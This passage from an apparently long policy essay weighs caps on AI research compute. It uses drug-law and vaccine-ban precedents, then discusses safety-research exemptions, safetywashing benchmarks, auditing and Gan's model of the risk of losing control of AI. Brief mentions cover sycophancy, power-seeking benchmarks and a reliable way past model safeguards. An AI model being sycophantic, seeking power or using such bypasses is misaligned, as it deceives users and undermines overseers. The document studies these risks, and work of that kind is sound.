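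Nutt (2015), a neuroscientist at Imperial College London, argues in *Illegal Drugs Laws* that drug laws have effectively banned research on many medical drugs for over 50 years. He and two colleagues had made the case in more detail in a 2013 article, which the college's *Drug laws censor science* describes. They reported that a British licence to hold these drugs took about a year to get and cost thousands of pounds, and that only three of the country's several thousand hospitals had one. Every hospital could hold heroin, which is more dangerous but has a recognised medical use in Britain. One manufacturer wanted at least £100,000 to make 100 doses of psilocybin for a trial.

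The rule is also circular, according to the article. A drug stays in the strictest category because it has no accepted medical use, and scientists can't easily find a use because it is in that category. A training-run cap could have the same problem if regulators required proof that a safety method worked on large models before allowing anyone to train the models needed to test it.

According to Nutt and his colleagues, studies of the drugs' harms continued while work on possible treatments almost stopped. Recreational use also continued, and American police arrested 660,000 people for possessing cannabis in 2011 alone. The controls therefore stopped scientists, who apply for licences, much more effectively than the people they were aimed at. Manufacturers have also designed new drugs to fall outside the treaties, and authorities have detected more than 1,400 since 2009, according to *How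 can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits*. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could respond similarly to California's SB 27 by automating research with models just below the bill's threshold.

Research resumed slowly and mostly with private money. Small charities paid for much of it, and some scientists worked unpaid. By 2013 Britain's Medical Research Council had agreed to fund a trial of psilocybin for depression that didn't respond to other treatment. Hilton (2022) recounts that Nutt still had trouble getting ethical approval. Governments sometimes made exceptions for a particular product. Britain put Sativex, a cannabis extract for multiple sclerosis, in a looser category so that doctors could prescribe it, but did not reclassify cannabis itself.

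The size of the loss is unknown because Nutt and his colleagues relied on examples and had no comparison group. They noted that scientists had published relatively little on the brain's cannabis receptors, but conceded that this might be partly because the receptors had only recently been discovered. Nutt has also long disputed the policy, and the British government dismissed him as chair of its drugs advisory council in 2009.

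### Streptococcal vaccines

Group A streptococcus commonly causes sore throats and can lead to rheumatic fever, which can permanently damage the heart. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, says the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year worldwide and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s.

The FDA's 1979 rule actually prohibited using the bacteria, or anything derived from them, in vaccines, but the practical result was much as Grace describes. *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, a World Health Organization plan for developing a vaccine, notes that scientists reported no vaccine trial for 25 years. The FDA revoked the rule in 2006, calling it "both obsolete and a perceived impediment" to a vaccine.

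The ban rested largely on one small study. *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* explains that between 1965 and 1967, doctors in Boston gave 21 healthy children repeated injections of a crude vaccine. Two developed rheumatic fever and a third possibly did. But all 21 had a sibling who had had the disease, so they may have been unusually susceptible, and all three who fell ill had caught a streptococcal infection first. Without an unvaccinated comparison group, the doctors couldn't tell whether the vaccine was to blame. In the 1970s, scientists vaccinated volunteers and then deliberately exposed them to the bacteria. *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape* reports that the vaccines were up to 89 percent effective, with no serious side effects.

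All the research that the rule stopped was protective, and the 25-year gap suggests that foreign scientists didn't take it over. Still, the ban didn't necessarily delay a vaccine by 25 years. Scientists ran only five trials in roughly the two decades that followed, and in 2024 there was still no licensed vaccine. According to *The Thousand Faces of Invasive Group A Streptococcal Infections*, the main obstacle is that nobody knows which immune response shows that a person is protected, which makes it hard to choose what to put in a vaccine. If the ban did delay a vaccine, a very large number of people could have died as a result. By Grace's figure, a vaccine that prevented a tenth of the deaths would save 50,000 lives for each year it arrived sooner.

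The FDA took 27 years to withdraw a rule based on evidence from 21 children. A compute cap could also stay in force after the evidence no longer supports it, especially under a treaty like the one MIRI proposed, where either the United States or China could block a change. Regular reviews, like the quarterly ones planned under SB 27, would make that less likely.

### Limits of the comparison

Critics of a rule look for cases in which rules did harm, and less dramatic cases get less attention. In one less dramatic case, the University of California tightened laboratory safety after a research assistant died from burns in a December 2008 fire. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, compared chemistry groups that do experiments with groups that only do theory or computing, 592 in all. Publications by the experimental groups fell by about 3 percent relative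 to the others, which was too little to distinguish from zero. However, the groups that had used dangerous chemicals the most afterward used fewer flammable compounds and fewer hazardous ones that they didn't already know.

Those chemists could keep studying the same questions with safer materials. Stem cell scientists at rich universities could find another funder, but nobody could test a streptococcal vaccine without using some part of the bacteria. The damage a compute cap does to AI safety research will probably also depend on whether researchers have a substitute, such as an existing model they can study instead of a new one.

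Paper counts are a crude measure of the harm any of these restrictions did. Losing one vaccine trial could matter more than losing a hundred papers, and the counts can't show whether a restriction prevented an accident or an attack.

### Evidence that restraint works

Grace lists the streptococcal vaccine ban for a different reason, to answer people who think nobody can slow a valuable technology. She argues that societies do it all the time, and her other examples include nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and the early limits on recombinant DNA. She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Carlsmith similarly sees many precedents for very large efforts once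 political will is high.

A rule that stopped vaccine trials for 25 years did great harm if the vaccines would have worked, but it also shows that a government can hold back a useful technology for a generation. The stem cell limits are a less encouraging precedent for slowing AI, because American scientists had largely got around them within six years.

Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists are most likely to work around a restriction if their field is exciting, if they can get money elsewhere and if they disagree with the reasons for it. AI clearly meets the first condition, and AI companies have plenty of money. It is less certain that AI researchers would disagree with the reasons for a restriction. Most stem cell scientists opposed Bush's policy, whereas more than 1,200 AI workers, including several companies' chief scientists, have asked for the means to slow their own field.

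## Exempting safety research and reserving compute for it

A government that wants to slow AI without slowing safety research could exempt safety research from the cap. Under an R&D share cap, auditors wouldn't count the chips a company used for safety research. Under a training-run cap, regulators could license a safety experiment that exceeded the limit, much as the NIH let ten virus projects continue during its funding pause. Under a limit on chips, regulators could set some aside for safety groups.

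An exemption gives companies a reason to label capabilities research as safety research. Suppose a company under a 15 percent cap reports another 11 percent of its compute as safety research. If all of that is really capabilities research, the true share is 26 percent, and by Greenblatt's formula the company's research goes about 28 percent faster than it would at 15 percent, so companies that report honestly would fall behind.

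An exemption also doesn't require anyone to do safety research. A mandatory minimum level of compute for safety research does, and California's SB 27 would let the state's emergency office impose one. But like an exemption, a minimum needs a definition of safety research, because a company could otherwise meet it with mislabelled work.

### Research that serves both purposes

Projects can be mislabelled without anyone lying, because many are both safety and capabilities research. The best-known case is training on human feedback, which rewards correct and clever answers as well as harmless ones, because people rate all of them highly.

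Interpretability research can also serve both safety and product development. Researchers have found features inside models that respond to bugs in code. A safety team could use such a feature to catch a model that plants bugs on purpose, while a product team could use it to train the model to write cleaner code. An auditor who saw only the original experiment couldn't tell which use would follow.

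Safety research can also save compute. Anthropic reduced the extra inference compute needed by its classifiers for dangerous requests from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent. If the classifiers screened all traffic, this freed about 18 percent of the chips that had been answering and screening the same requests. The company could use those chips to train its next model.

Research on supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors is even harder to classify. A developer needs such methods to keep a very capable model honest, but also to train it on tasks that no human can grade. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an AI safety textbook, advises researchers to watch for such effects on capabilities and favour work that speeds up safety more. That is sensible advice for a researcher choosing a project, but a regulator would need a rule that still worked when a company preferred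 to speed up capabilities.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Many safety scores improve whenever a model becomes more capable, so an auditor cannot reliably identify safety research by checking whether a project improves a model's safety scores.

Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. In the table, 100 percent means an identical ranking, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

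| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising strong models | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding bias in decisions about people | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
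| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so by this measure the first four safety benchmarks were hard to tell apart from them. A company could train a larger model, report better scores on all four and present them as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They found it hard to predict which benchmarks would have this problem, and recommend that designers of safety benchmarks publish each benchmark's correlation with capabilities.

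How closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend on which of its scores is used. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether models can identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. The benchmark's main score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. The main score was also easy to game, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

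Newer results suggest that safety and capability are separate enough for safety research to matter. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights in daily life, scores models on both capability and avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also concludes that safety and capability improve only partly together, and that safety training reduced agents' weaknesses by more than greater capability alone would predict.

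An auditor could therefore use benchmarks that don't track capability as evidence that a project improved safety, but those benchmarks wouldn't prove that it improved only safety. For example, human feedback could make a model both less sycophantic and better at programming, and the company would keep both improvements.

### Strict definitions and expert judgement

One remedy is Dean and Larsen's strict definition, which exempts only work with no benefit for capabilities. Their reporting categories are a little looser because they exempt R&D with "minimal" effects on capabilities, a difference that could matter to a company's lawyers. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are unclear, but think the exact position of the line matters little as long as no company can use the exempt compute to advance capabilities a lot.

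Under a strict reading of the exemption, the cap would cover training on human feedback and much research on supervising stronger AI. Tests for deception and most monitoring would probably stay exempt. Safety teams whose work improved the product would have to compete with capabilities teams for scarce chips, although the company would have a commercial reason to fund them. Work that nobody can sell, which companies are most likely to neglect, would stay exempt.

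Westover and Sheffield also want a definition that reasonable experts would apply the same way. They would exempt "narrow safety activities", but suggest dropping this exemption if auditors find it too hard to apply. Safety research would then count toward the cap.

Auditors could instead judge each project. In the AI Futures Project's version, a company would have to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research and could keep the results private. Auditors would confirm that the work was about safety, then estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its best models. Regulators would adjust the minimum based on those gains. This would allow useful projects that mix safety and capabilities research, which a strict definition of safety research would exclude.

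An exemption for safety research would also be hard to audit. The company knows far more than the auditors about what an experiment might lead to, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work. Westover makes a related objection to safety cases, arguing that when nobody knows how to prove that a powerful model is safe, assessors have to rely on loose judgement while companies press them to approve, and dangerous work can continue with official approval. Auditors who had to estimate the future value of a research project would be open to the same pressure. A broad definition of safety research would make their job harder. IFP, for example, would let resources move into making society more resilient to AI as well as making models safer, and a company could fit many projects under that definition.

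### Reserved compute with published results

The AI Futures Project's preferred remedy is publication, which avoids most of these judgements. A company that used its reserved safety compute to find a better training method would have to share the method with every competitor. The project credits the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring the proposal.

The plan would start small:

1. Regulators set the minimum at about 5 percent of a company's compute, low enough to be tolerable even if the company effectively spent all of it on capabilities.
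2. The company publishes the results of every job that uses this compute, and all the code except for types that regulators have exempted in advance, such as code that reveals how a model is built.
3. Researchers who want to withhold more can ask outside auditors, who see the complete records and make sure that the company publishes any advance in capabilities.
4. Regulators adjust the rules until the compute produces progress on safety without too much progress on capabilities, and then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent.

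Even the first step, a minimum of 25 percent, would be about seven times the share that a company like Anthropic has used for safety research. By the estimates given earlier, 60 percent of Anthropic's compute went to R&D and about 6 percent of that went to safety research, which is 3.6 percent of the total. Gan points to a comparable demand from 2024, when the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of AI R&D spending. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies accepted in September 2026 requires monitoring and audits but doesn't set an amount of compute for safety.

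Starting with a small safety reserve limits how much extra capabilities research a company could do by misusing it. The August proposal leaves about 5 percent of compute for capabilities research. If a company also spent all of a 25 percent safety reserve on capabilities, the total would be about 30 percent, six times the intended share. Misusing a 5 percent reserve would only double the intended share.

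Publishing a discovery removes the company's private advantage, but the field can still speed up because every company, including those in China, can use the discovery without waiting for a leak. A company that cared more about reaching powerful AI soon than about reaching it first might not mind losing that advantage. The AI Futures Project accounts for some capabilities progress in its estimates, and is warier of revealing research methods under an American rule than under an international agreement. It notes that the extra harm depends on whether Chinese companies would have stolen the methods anyway.

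The rule could also make the safety research worse. If a company had to publish the code behind every experiment, it might keep its best models and training methods out of safety work. Its safety researchers could end up using small or outdated models, and findings from those don't always carry over to production models. Experiments on an unreleased model, like the ones Anthropic's agents ran on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, may be more useful, but publishing all the code and data from them could reveal how the company trains its models.

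Exceptions for secret code reduce this drawback but bring back part of the original problem, since somebody has to decide whether a company is hiding a trade secret or a capabilities project. That decision should be easier than classifying all research, because auditors would only have to consider what the company wanted to withhold. Some safety results would also need an exception, such as a reliable way to get past a model's safeguards, which would help criminals if the company published it before fixing the weakness.

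The AI Futures Project is unsure of the details but wants companies and the government to try a minimum reserve of 5 to 20 percent of compute for safety research soon. It also suggests combining the reserve with a waiting period for new models. Safety researchers could use the newest models during the wait, but only on the reserved compute, and the company could not do safety research on any other compute. This would stop a team from getting early access to a new model by calling a secret project safety research. The drawback is that a company would break the rule if it did more safety research than the reserve allowed.

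### Chips for outside researchers

A company could also meet the AI Futures Project's minimum by giving compute to safety nonprofits. If a company with a million H100-equivalents donated 1 percent of them, outside researchers would have 10,000, about 125 times the capacity of the cluster the Center for AI Safety opened in 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, a year's use would be worth $175 million.

Donating chip-hours to nonprofits would reduce the incentive to cheat, because a nonprofit doesn't usually have a commercial model to improve. It would also let a company support safety research without publishing its own code. But a company that chose the recipients could favour groups whose results it hoped to use, or groups that seldom criticised it. An independent body could avoid this by collecting the donated chip-hours and awarding them to researchers.

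A public compute reserve would go further and give researchers access to chips without depending on any company. Britain's Isambard-AI is a partial example, though safety researchers share it with other fields. Governments could pay for a larger reserve through a tax on AI chips, an idea Gan traces to the economist Charles Jones. They could also take a share of the chips directly. One in every thousand H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes in 2026 would come to 23,000, more than four times the size of Isambard-AI.

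Such a reserve would help most under a limit on chip production, which would raise prices and leave universities bidding against the largest companies. It would do little for researchers who mainly lack access to developers' newest models. They could use the reserve to train their own models and run open ones, but they would still need a developer's permission to examine its newest model. The rules for sharing the reserve would also matter, since leading universities have taken most of the time on America's national computing systems.

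### Gan's model of who should give up compute

A company that has to use more chips for safety research must take them from something else. Gan's economic model compares taking them from customers with taking them from capabilities research.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do all of a company's programming and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company starts by giving 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

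Throughout the period there is some danger that people permanently lose control of AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper, divides this danger into two parts. State risk comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and grows with every month of use. Step risk comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and grows with every gain in ability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both:

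monthly danger = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total danger over the period)

A danger of 1 percent a month for a year, for example, adds up to 0.12, which gives an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

A regulator then divides the compute to make this chance as low as possible, within two limits. Gan caps customers' loss of service at 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No level of ability may arrive more than 12 months late, to reduce the risk that a rival overtakes the company.

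Taking chips from capabilities research for safety research slows AI progress by about three days over the whole period for each percentage point taken, while taking them from customers doesn't change the pace. Slower progress gives researchers longer to learn before each new level of ability, but it also exposes people for longer to the models already in use. On Gan's main assumptions, the extra learning matters more, so a chip taken from capabilities research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

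The delay hurts customers, however, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research would release at the end of the takeoff period. Gan finds that the better source of compute for safety research depends on how much of the company's compute customers could use after that point. If they could use more than 63.5 percent, the compute for safety should come from customers now, because a delay would hurt them too much later. Below that threshold, capabilities research should give up some as well.

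If customers provide all the extra compute, raising safety research's constant share from 5 to 14.8 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the company does more of the research early, the chance falls to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. In that version, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5 percent by the time AI is halfway through its gains in ability. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained reduces all the later danger, and because customers lose less when models are weaker and chips are fewer.

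If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. The drop is smaller in percentage points, but in both cases the risk falls by just under half.

The case for slowing capabilities research gets stronger when the regulator is willing to take more from customers:

| Service that customers may lose | Only customers give up compute | Capabilities research may give some up, and customers can use all the chips freed later | Capabilities research may give some up, but customers can't use more chips later |
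|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

The figures show the chance of catastrophe, which starts at 75 percent. It hardly matters whether capabilities research also gives up compute when the total sacrifice is small. When the sacrifice is large, customers have so little compute left that taking more from them becomes very costly, and slowing capabilities research can halve the remaining risk.

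Gan's advice to start high conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5 percent and work up to 25. The AI Futures Project starts low because nobody has tested the publication rule, while Gan assumes that regulators can already see and control how a company uses its chips. The two plans are compatible if regulators finish testing before the takeoff period begins. Once it begins, 18 months would leave little time for a gradual increase.

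The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends mainly on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan took the starting risk and the benefit of research not from data but from the AI Futures Project's deliberately rough example, in which careful regulation lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. With these numbers, safety research halves the danger about every eight months with 5 percent of compute, and about every six months with 14.8 percent. If it were only a tenth as productive, slowing capabilities research would reduce the danger less than taking the same compute from customers, because the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning.

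In the main version of the model, the danger ends when the takeoff period ends, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Gan also tried a version in which the danger continues after takeoff. With safety research at a constant share and the same 11.5 percent sacrifice, the chance of catastrophe in that version was above 99 percent.

Where extra safety compute should come from depends partly on how a company uses its compute now. If capabilities research takes more than about 64 percent, cutting its share by one percentage point causes so little delay that the compute should come from there, regardless of how much customers could use later. Anthropic may already be above that threshold. Its filing for a public share sale implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That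 figure includes free users and some safety work, so the share for capabilities research could still be below 64 percent. Gan nevertheless concludes from those accounts that extra safety compute should come from slowing capabilities research. A cap on R&D's share of compute would do this if the freed chips went to safety.

Gan assumes that the value of the service to customers grows with the square root of the compute used to provide it, so four times the compute makes it worth twice as much. If the value grew with the fourth root instead, capabilities research should always contribute some of the compute reserved for safety research. If the value grew in direct proportion to compute, customers should provide all of that reserve.

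The model also has only one company, and the 12-month deadline stands in for its rivals. Gan tested how a regulator would fare if it had to choose fixed shares without knowing how safety research works. With the 11.5 percent sacrifice, not knowing how productive the research was raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points over the best choice available. Not knowing whether the research also advanced capabilities raised it by up to 5.9 points if customers could use all the chips freed later. In the model, a regulator therefore gains far more from learning whether safety research also advances capabilities than from learning how productive it is.
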